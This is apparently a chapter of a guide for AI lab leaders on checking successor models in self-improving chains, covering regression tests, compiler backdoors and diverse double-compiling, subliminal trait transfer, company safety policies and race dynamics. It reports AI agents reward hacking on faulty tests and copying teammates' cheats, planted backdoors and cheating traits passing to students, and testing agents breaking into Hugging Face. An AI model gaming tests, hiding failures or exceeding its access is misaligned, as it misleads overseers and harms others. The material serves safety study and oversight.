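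Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the progress at the leading companies depends on open questions and how much on raising known scores. It is also unclear whether agents will acquire the judgment they lack. For now, a leader can hand over a question once somebody has written a score for it that is hard to cheat, held back a second test from another subject, and given each agent a different starting point. If nobody can write such a score, it is still worth having agents build and run the experiments. But a person who knows the subject should review each idea the agents want to abandon, and the size of the test that convinced them, while there is still money to try the idea properly.

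## Checking the successor and the faults it may inherit

Before a successor takes over any work, the leader needs to know whether it does the work better than the current version and whether it has kept or gained a fault. One test is rarely enough to establish both. Suppose a successor fixes more bugs than the current version but writes a user's password into a log file once in every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks will show the improvement but has less than a one in ten chance of showing the fault.

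### Rerunning the old tests

Programmers look for lost abilities with *regression tests*, which check whether the new version can still do everything the old one could. The total score can hide losses. If the current version passes 800 of 1,000 old tasks and the successor passes 830, the successor may have gained 80 tasks and lost 50. The leader needs to know if most of those 50 involve databases. A model's answers vary from run to run, so testers should repeat those 50 tasks several times before counting them as lost.

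When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, the model got worse at some reading tests and at translating French into English. OpenAI greatly reduced these losses by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. Quintin Pope cites this case in a research agenda on AI systems that improve other AI systems.

Once both versions pass nearly all the old tests, the leader can't use those tests to tell which version is better, and also has to add harder tasks. Some tests must stay hidden from whoever builds the successor. In a bootstrapped chain, the builders include the current version, so its agents must have no access to the hidden tests, and those tests must stay out of the training data.

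All of these checks can miss slow drift. Pope describes a model that filters its successor's training data with a slight bias, which makes the successor a little more biased, and so on with each new version. Suppose two viewpoints start out equally common in the data, and every version keeps 5% more of one than of the other. After one step the favoured viewpoint makes up 51.2% of the text, a change few tests would detect. After 20 steps it makes up 73%. A leader who compares each successor only with the version before it will see 20 tiny changes, so it is worth comparing each successor with a much older version too.

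People can also only write tests for changes they have thought of. To find the others, Pope's team planned to sample many conversations from both versions, group them by content and look for groups that come mostly from one version. If 90% of the positive statements about geese come from the successor, its training has probably made it more positive about geese.

Finally, the leader should keep the old version in working order so that the team can undo the step. The team also needs a record of what each version produced. If a successor has been at work for two months before anyone finds the fault, its code and training examples will already be spread through the project, and bringing back the old model won't remove them.

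### A flaw that the source code does not show

Compiler writers faced the problem of inherited faults long before AI companies did. The best-known account is *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the Turing Award lecture by Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system. Thompson uses a harmless example to show that a compiler can carry something that does not appear in its source code.

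In the language C, programmers write invisible characters with a backslash, such as \n for a new line. Suppose they want to add \v for a vertical tab. The existing compiler rejects \v, so they first write the character's number, 11, into the source of the new compiler. Compiling that source produces a compiler that accepts \v, so they can then replace the 11 in the source with \v. The source no longer contains the number, but each later compiler gets it from the compiler that translated its source.

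Thompson showed that a compiler can pass on a flaw in the same way. He changed the compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, the result also accepted a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second change, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it translated a compiler. He compiled this version once and then removed both changes from the source, but every compiler built from the clean source with the flawed compiler still had the flaw. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." According to Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), Thompson tried the trick on another group at Bell Labs, who never found it.

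The usual check on a bootstrapped compiler is to have it compile its own source code twice and compare the outputs. This doesn't detect an inherited flaw that is present in both outputs, because they still match.

Something similar can happen in AI. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested self-modifying coding agents and found that a flaw introduced during one period of improvement often survived further rounds on clean tasks.

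### Wheeler's second compiler

David Wheeler's remedy brings in a compiler from outside the chain. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was built from its own source by an earlier copy of itself, it works like this:

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source with an independent compiler. Call the resulting program X.
2. Use X to translate the same source again. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

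X will look different from the suspect compiler because another compiler produced it. But X should behave as the source specifies, so its output, Y, should be exactly what a clean compiler would have produced. If the suspect compiler has a hidden flaw, Y lacks it, so Y and the suspect compiler differ.

Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, the large compiler that Pitrat's CAIA relied on. The independent compiler can be slow, and it can have flaws as long as they don't affect this job. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers to escape detection. The suspect compiler must also always give exactly the same output for the same input. Wheeler recommends first checking that the original build can be repeated. He found that it often couldn't, because organisations hadn't recorded everything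 that went into it.

Even a perfect match shows only that the program corresponds to its source. Somebody still has to read the source to make sure it contains nothing harmful.

### What an independent line could mean for models

Wheeler's comparison can't be applied directly to language models. Two training runs that start from different random numbers produce different networks, even when nothing is wrong with either. No source text specifies how a model should answer every question, so a difference between two networks doesn't show which one is at fault.

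A leader could still use the idea by having the team train two small successors with the same code and the same human-written data. The current version would write and mark the synthetic data for one, and a model from another company would do it for the other. The team would then compare how the two successors behave. A fault that appears only in the first probably came from the current version. This would take an extra training run and many hours of reading, so it makes more sense with small models than with the final one.

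*Beyond Trusting Trust* (McDanel, 2025) suggests giving the same coding task to several independent models and looking for discrepancies between their programs. A flaw that one model inserts would then stand out, unless the others insert it too.

But models from different companies are less independent than they seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had erred at random. On another set with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Mistakes were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models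 Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more alike as models become more capable.

These are mistakes on exam questions, and a deliberately planted flaw may be much less likely to appear in two companies' models at once. But for ordinary errors, a second model gives less protection than a fully independent one would, and the protection seems to weaken as both models improve. DeepSeek found answers from OpenAI's models in its web crawl, which shows one way that one company's models can influence another's.

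### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a trait of its teacher from data that has nothing to do with the trait. They called this *subliminal learning*, and reading the training data would not reveal it.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell a teacher model that it loves a certain animal, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student, which starts as a copy of the same model without being told this, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists. They then ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", using 50 wordings and collecting 100 answers to each.

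When the animal was the wolf, the untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers, and the student, trained only on numbers, did so in up to 50.4%. But the effect was fragile. Both figures come from runs with the model's standard opening instruction ("You are Qwen…"). When the researchers removed that instruction from the final questions, the same student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers.

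Cloud and colleagues also found that the preference passed from teacher to student when both came from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training on those numbers shifts the student in nearly the same direction. In the same network, that direction also means loving that animal, but in a different network it would mean something else. When the researchers reversed the shift inside the student, more than half of the trait disappeared.

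Later experiments passed on traits that would worry a leader more than a fondness for wolves. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of questions with women's names and 0% of those with men's. A regression test without names would have missed this. They also made a teacher cheat in a chess program where cheating was the only way to win. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before training. Students trained on numbers from an unaltered teacher did so in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers did not by itself cause the increase.

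Researchers disagree about whether the effect occurs when the whole network is trained. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small add-on to the network, a common money-saving method called LoRA, but not when they trained the whole network. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it with full training, though in a much smaller model. Both results may be right for the models concerned, so a company can't assume that full training will prevent the effect.

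Tang and colleagues also found evidence that teacher and student may not need a shared base. They ran thousands of trials on number lists and counted how often a student preferred the animal more strongly than every comparison student did. This happened in 97% of trials when teacher and student came from the same model, and the typical rise among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting numbers and had seen their data in a different order, it happened in 19% of trials, with a typical rise of under one point. On that evidence, a teacher from another family is much safer but not completely safe.

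The difference largely disappeared in the kind of distillation that DeepSeek used to combine its V4 specialists, in which the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's next-word probabilities. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students that shared a model with their teacher had no consistent advantage. Part of the reason is that the teacher's probabilities for the word "bear" are slightly too high at many points, even when the text never mentions bears, and the student learns from them. Removing the animal names from the calculation cut the effect sharply.

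When the current version writes training data for its successor, a leader therefore has poor evidence that the successor is free of faults just because the data looks free of them. The team has to test the successor's behaviour, including in unusual situations, or examine its internals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) examines how training changed the student model's weights and uses those changes to identify the trait it acquired, without access to the training data.

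### Cheating that spreads between agents

Faults can also spread among the agents that build the successor, without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The rules forbade writing code to suit the test and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly.

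Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid also put the agents in teams with a shared file that showed what teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even with an empty file, 33% cheated in the first round. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted.

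Catching the cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the next agents could still read the rejected code, and 59 of 172 agents then cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better when it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it.

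Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The most useful result for a chain of versions is that agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems within the same conversation, against 32% for agents whose first problem had involved no such example. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, close to the usual rate. Starting new agents removes most of the habit, provided that they can't read the old code. But if the team puts the accepted work into the successor's training data, the successor itself could learn to cheat. Vaid doesn't settle whether this would happen, and recommends accepting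 work only after it has passed hidden tests.

### A small risk over many steps

Suppose each step has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that nobody notices. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one such fault is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). A check that catches nine in ten of these faults lowers the risk per step to 0.1% and the risk over 20 steps to about 2%.

| Number of steps | 1% risk per step | With a check that catches nine in ten |
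|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,500 | Almost 100% | 78% |

The last row has as many steps as CAIA had versions. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real risk for language models, but it shows that a check good enough for a short chain can be inadequate for a long one.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning a fault at one step doesn't change the chance of a fault at another. If they aren't independent, the leader's risk can be lower than calculated. For example, if one company in 100 has a bad process that introduces a fault at every step, and the other 99 never introduce any, the average risk per step is 1%. But the chance that a randomly chosen company has a fault after 20 steps is still 1%.

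Dependence between the checks is more worrying. A fault missed at step 3 is still there at step 4, when the team tests the next successor. If each check had an independent 90% chance of finding it, old faults would rarely last, and the chance of an undetected fault in the twentieth successor would be only about 0.1%. But if the check misses one fault in ten because it can't detect that kind of fault at all, repeating it doesn't help and the risk stays at 2%. The shared mistakes that Kim and colleagues measured make this a realistic concern when models do the checking. The problem is worse if the current version does the checking and the inherited fault affects its judgment, because missing one fault then makes it more likely to miss the next.

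### Why a system can't simply prove its successor safe

A proof would avoid these probabilities, and designs such as the Gödel machine rely on proof for every change. But a system is limited in what it can prove about a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does.

Suppose a system acts only when it can prove an action safe, and it is considering a successor that uses the same rule and the same logic. It can't examine all of the successor's future actions in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. Since both use the same logic, the system would have to prove that everything its own logic proves is true.

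*Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, rules this out. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it formally for any logic at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic. If such a logic can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", then it can already prove X. A system with the general guarantee could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1 is true", so by the theorem it could also prove that 0 = 1. Its logic would then be contradictory and so could prove anything, including that every action is safe.

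Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-modifying AI in 2013 and called it the *Löbian obstacle*. They wanted agents that could approve successors like themselves indefinitely, as identical tiles cover a floor, which is why LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* has that title. A stronger logic can prove a weaker one sound, so a system could approve a successor that reasons less powerfully, but then each successor would have to be weaker than the last, which defeats the purpose of building them. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such an agent can't even affirm that its own present reasoning is sound.

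There are partial ways round it:

- The designers can forbid the system to rewrite certain parts of its code, such as the part that checks proofs. This leaves less to prove, but the system can never improve those parts.
- The system can settle for probabilities. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a partial escape, and its own construction demands only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.
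- Logicians can weaken the rules that the theorem depends on. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle this way.

The obstacle makes little practical difference to today's leaders, because nobody can yet define "safe" for a language model precisely enough to prove that a model is safe. The theorem doesn't show that a successor is untrustworthy, and it still allows narrower proofs, such as a proof that a faster routine gives the same output as the old one. But it does mean that even a far more capable system couldn't give its leader a complete proof that its successor will behave well, so the leader would still need to test the successor.

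### Who should do the checking

The current version is the obvious candidate to check its successor, since it can read far more code and answers than people can. But Kim and colleagues found that when a model marked others by comparing their answers with its own, it overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate.

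Grading a successor against the current version's answers can penalize it for being more accurate. Suppose the current version gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the successor gets those 80 and 10 more. Both get the remaining 10 wrong, and they give the same wrong answer to 6 of them. Judged by the current version's answers, the successor scores 86, although 90 of its answers are right. A successor that had learned nothing and repeated the current version's answers would score 100. The current version is better used to search for possible faults, which people or tests can then confirm, than to give the final mark.

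Staff don't share the model's blind spots, but they may no longer understand the work they approve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who writes that he barely looks at raw code anymore. The paper proposes testing whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis.

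The auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a new training recipe or a finished experiment, and study it before telling the team. They would then question the team for up to about 90 minutes. The team could use AI tools to find and display its work, but not to produce answers. For every important aspect of the work, at least one team member would have to explain the design, how the code behaves and why the team made its choices. A failure would halt any release that depends on the work, including use inside the company, until the team put it right. Failing wouldn't count against anyone in a performance review, so that people have less reason to bluff.

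The auditors could examine only a sample. If the team's understanding is inadequate in a quarter of its projects, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one case. If it is inadequate in 5%, a 99% chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume independence, and they give the chance of discovering that a problem exists, not of finding every badly understood project.

Comprehension audits would probably do a lot to stop people approving work they haven't read, but they would do little about subliminal learning. Bodkin and colleagues don't expect staff to explain a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands, which is reasonable, because nobody could pass otherwise. A team could therefore explain every line of its data pipeline and pass the audit, yet still have transmitted a teacher model's hidden trait to the successor.

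Outside evaluators have less reason to want the successor approved, but many see only the finished model. A voluntary standard that Bodkin and colleagues describe covers evaluators' access to models, data and documents, but not to the code, the development process or the people involved. Evaluators who work inside the company for months can see how the successor was made, which matters if a fault came from the current version's data or from a habit its agents picked up.

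Both Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to embed outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. They publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

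Evaluators also have to test a successor before it starts helping to build the next version. Companies use their new models internally before they release them, and Bodkin and colleagues note that serious incidents have already involved models the public couldn't use. By the time customers see a successor, it may have been writing code and training data for the next version for months, so an evaluation timed for the public release would come too late.

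## Deciding when to take the next step

When a successor has passed its tests, the leader has already made several decisions about it and still has the hardest ones to make. In a company that trains large models, "taking the step" covers at least six decisions:

| Decision | What it commits | How easily the leader can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the successor's goal | Staff time | Easily, until training starts |
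| Start its training | Thousands of chips for weeks or months | The team can stop, but the money is gone |
| Let it work inside the company | Access to code, data and internal systems | Access is easy to withdraw, but the successor's changes are harder to find |
| Let it build the next version | The next version's code, training data and marks | With difficulty, because its work spreads through the next version |
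| Release it | The company's reputation and its users' safety | The company can close a service, but can't recall a model that people have downloaded |
| Stop or go back | Time, and perhaps a lead over rivals | Easily, by starting again |

The step is letting the successor build the next version. This gets less public attention than a release, and a company can do it without noticing. If researchers start using the successor for their work just because it is available, it takes over building the next version without anyone deciding that it should.

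Pitrat made all these decisions for CAIA himself, and a bad one did little harm because he could regenerate the whole system with one command. Companies divide up such decisions. At OpenAI, people still set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI also sets some goals years ahead. It said in September 2026 that it had met its target of an automated "research intern", and it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a target partly determines each later decision, because every version built along the way has to take over more research than the last.

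### What three companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish rules for what they will do once AI can carry out much of AI research.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is that progress is twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has sustained without much help from AI, and that automation plausibly explains much of the change. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall, then a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain.

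OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of ability to help with AI research. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. The sign would be either a superhuman research agent or several months in which improvements as large as the one from o1 to o3 take a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024.

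Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, also has two levels. Models reach the lower one when their use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. They reach the higher one when they can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds differ more than their wording suggests. Progress that used to take a year would have to take six months to meet Anthropic's second test and about ten weeks to meet OpenAI's. The companies use different baselines, so the comparison is rough, but OpenAI's test would clearly be met later. Google gives no figure.

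Anthropic has changed its definition twice since April and admits that it has been hard to make precise. In July it addressed a difficult case, in which a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI help brings it back to normal. AI is then doing a great deal of the work, but Anthropic would not count the doubling test as met, because the pace might well stay steady. That makes sense if the aim is to catch the start of runaway acceleration. But the test is weak as a warning that people have handed over most of the research, and for that the company would have to rely on its other test, full replacement of its staff.

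| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company tests for the threshold | Its own written assessment, with no fixed set of tests | Automated tests, then deeper studies if its safety group wants them | Early-warning tests, plus evidence of how much AI speeds up its own research |
| What follows | Much stronger security, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, published risk reports | At High, stronger security; at Critical, a halt to development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a reviewed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
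| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the safety group | An "appropriate governance function" |

The companies' rules apply at different stages. OpenAI's rules require training to stop when a model reaches the Critical level. Google requires a review before a release and before "high-risk" internal use, which includes automating AI research, but not before further development. A Google team could therefore keep training a model that had crossed the threshold, but would need approval to let it build its successor. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use poses much greater risks than earlier ones, so the model could work on the next version for up to 30 days before the analysis is published.

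All three companies judge for themselves whether they have reached the threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that for GPT-5.5, OpenAI named outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. The evaluators now embedded at OpenAI and Anthropic may help. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes a similar complaint about Google, whose governance section is a single paragraph. Inside evidence is worth using because a company knows better than anyone how much faster its own research has become, but the company also has the most to lose from concluding that it has reached the threshold.

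### Who can set the rules aside

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay in only two situations, both of which require that it has, or is about to have, a model over the research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

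Neither promise covers what seems the most likely situation, in which several companies are close and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risks that rivals pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve the decision.

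*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary published the day the new policy came out, replies to people who saw this as a retreat that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made none. That is true, and the current text is probably a better guide to what the company would do. Still, a promise to pause puts more pressure on the company than a promise to think hard about pausing, because the company would have to publicly retract a promise to pause if it decided to continue.

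At OpenAI, the chief executive can accept any remaining risk, and the safety group cannot block a decision by withholding its advice. The company may also loosen its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also say publicly what it is doing and stay more protective than the other developer.

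### The pause of August 2026

OpenAI had to apply its rules in the summer of 2026, though over cybersecurity rather than self-improvement. In July, agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 7 August, the company concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached its Critical level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused some work and let other work continue. Right after the break-in, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed the affected projects one by one. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing to release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra were still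 on hold. Safety research was to resume first.

Monitoring, just one of the new precautions, takes extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. When the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This default is useful because an engineer who is unsure doesn't have to persuade others that the alert is real before pausing.

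On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the company's first Critical rating, along with stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at that level until the company has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI both wrote the safeguards and judged them, so the length of such a halt depends on how soon it can satisfy itself. Still, it did stop valuable work, which critics of voluntary rules might not have predicted. OpenAI had already said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

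### How much to change at once

OpenAI spent part of the delay on smaller training runs to see how models behaved before it risked the largest one. Every leader has to decide whether to delay a larger system for tests like these.

Suppose a team has ten changes ready, such as a new data filter and a new marking model. It builds one successor with all ten, and the successor starts inventing references. Any of the ten changes may have caused the fault, or any of the 45 pairs. If a single change caused it, the team can build a version with five of the changes, see which half contains the fault, and keep halving until one change is left. That takes at most four more builds. Pitrat could have done it in an afternoon, but four full training runs of a large model would take most of a year.

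With ten separate steps, the team would know at once which change caused the problem and could undo it without losing the other nine. But if a full check takes two weeks, ten steps need 20 weeks of checking, while one large step needs only two. Teams under that pressure tend to check less carefully. Anthropic used to repeat its full evaluations after three months' worth of improvements to a model, and found that its staff were prioritizing frequent tests over thorough ones. In October 2024 it changed the interval to six months' worth of improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), whichever came first.

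Small steps aren't automatically safer, because their risks add up. Splitting a large step into ten reduces the total risk only if each small step carries less than about a tenth of the original risk. Small steps often meet that condition, because a reviewer can understand one change far better than ten. But some faults appear only in full-size models, so trials on small models can't reveal them.

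A team can try changes separately on small models, then combine the ones that work in a single large run. It should use the same marking model throughout so that the scores stay comparable.

### A successor that is better at most things

Suppose each cycle now takes 20 weeks. A new successor scores higher overall and would cut the next cycle to 10 weeks, but it fails two tests that the current version passes. In one, it garbles dates from an obsolete file format. The other is a programming task with a faulty test that no correct program can pass. The current version stops and reports the problem, while the successor writes code that satisfies the faulty test. The team has repeated both tests several times and ruled out chance.

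The leader should weigh the two failures differently, even though they count equally in the total score. An ordinary program can convert the dates, but the other failure affects the work that the successor is about to take over. Building the next version involves thousands of programming tasks, some with faulty tests.

The leader could switch to the successor now and have the next version in 10 weeks. Keeping the current version would take 20 weeks and give up a system that is better at nearly everything. If the team can repair the successor's fault in three weeks, repairing it before switching would take 13 weeks in total. The leader could also split the work, using the successor to speed up routines whose output a program can compare exactly with the old output, while the current version keeps writing tests and marking answers.

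Rejecting the successor looks like a poor choice, because using it saves seven weeks even with the repair. Whether to skip the repair depends on how likely the fault is to spoil the next version. If that happens and the team finds out only at the end, the failed attempt will have taken 10 weeks, and the team will need three more for the repair and 10 to start again, or 23 in all. If the probability of this is p, skipping the repair takes 10 + 13p weeks on average. Repairing first takes 13 weeks, so skipping the repair is faster on average when p is below 3/13, or about 23%.

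That calculation understates the risk of skipping the repair. It assumes that the team will notice the damage, but a version trained on work that passes bad tests may learn to hide its own failures. If the fault survives into later versions, the delay is no longer limited to 13 weeks. I would give little weight to the average here, because repairing the fault first takes three weeks, and in the meantime the successor can do the work that can be checked exactly.

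The shorter cycle also creates pressure to shorten the checks, a risk that doesn't appear in the test scores. Four weeks of checks would take up a fifth of a 20-week cycle but two fifths of a 10-week one, and somebody will soon suggest trimming them. The leader should set a minimum time for checking before taking the step, while nobody is waiting for the next version.

### When a rival is deciding too

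A leader with no competitors can easily accept a three-week delay for a repair. The delay is harder to accept if a competitor is about to release a better model. Anthropic defends its conditional promises by arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. But every company can make this argument about the others, so all of them may go ahead even though each would prefer that everyone stopped.

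People often describe this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) tests that description with a simple model in which two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Each start brings a benefit of 1 to only the party that starts, and causes expected damage of r to both. If both start and the risks add up, each gets 1 − 2r. If only one starts, it gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. If neither does, both get 0.

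These are one party's payoffs for the values of r that Conitzer tried:

| | Both start | Only this party starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up, r = 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Risks add up, r = 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| Risks add up, r = 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| Risks don't add up, r = 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When the two parties' risks add together, starting changes a party's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other does. If r is below 1/2, both parties start and are better off than if neither had. Between 1/2 and 1, both still start but end up worse off than if neither had, which is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Above 1, starting lowers a party's own payoff, so even one that cares only about itself should not need persuading to stop.

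The last row covers a different case, in which self-improvement either always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which. A second attempt then adds no risk to the first. If the other party has started, this party does better by starting too, since it gets −1/2 instead of −3/2. If the other party holds back, this one should too. Both starting and both holding back are stable outcomes, but everyone prefers that nobody starts. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt.

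Conitzer compares the situation to that of two neighbours who like candles and live in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other gains nothing by refraining, because the house will burn down anyway if it is that flammable. It would be strange for both to light candles there, unless they had always lit tiny ones without harm and the shop now sold only huge ones. He suspects that AI companies are in a similar position, and that they expect each other to continue mainly because everyone always has.

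He thinks the truth probably lies between the two models. If a second attempt adds half as much risk as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 2/3 and 1, and a Stag Hunt when r is between 1 and 2. In a Stag Hunt, each side only needs good evidence that the other has stopped, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma an agreement also needs penalties, because each side would still gain by cheating. So people who think the danger is greater should, up to a point, be more hopeful about an agreement.

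The model assumes that both parties agree on r, but real companies don't. If one puts it at 1/4 and the other at 3/2, and the risks aren't additive, the optimist starts and the pessimist's best reply is to start too. A single confident company could therefore lead all the worried ones to start. The model also treats starting as a single event, whereas companies are handing over research a piece at a time. Conitzer responds that people could make the decision more clear-cut by defining a red line.

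### Offers to slow down together

Anthropic expects that it would slow or temporarily pause its own AI development if systems existed to verify a slowdown and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company could pause alone now, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change which developer leads.

Verifying a pause would be difficult. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to check that the others had stopped. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips and electricity they use have many other purposes. A laboratory that secretly continued could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic points to arms control treaties as evidence that verification is possible, but those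 treaties took decades to build.

It is hard to decide what should end a pause. Conitzer describes a working group that met at an October 2026 meeting of the safety organisation FAR.AI to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One member left because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they disagreed so widely because they were picturing different outcomes, from a stronger version of today's AI to something whose reasoning people couldn't follow at all.

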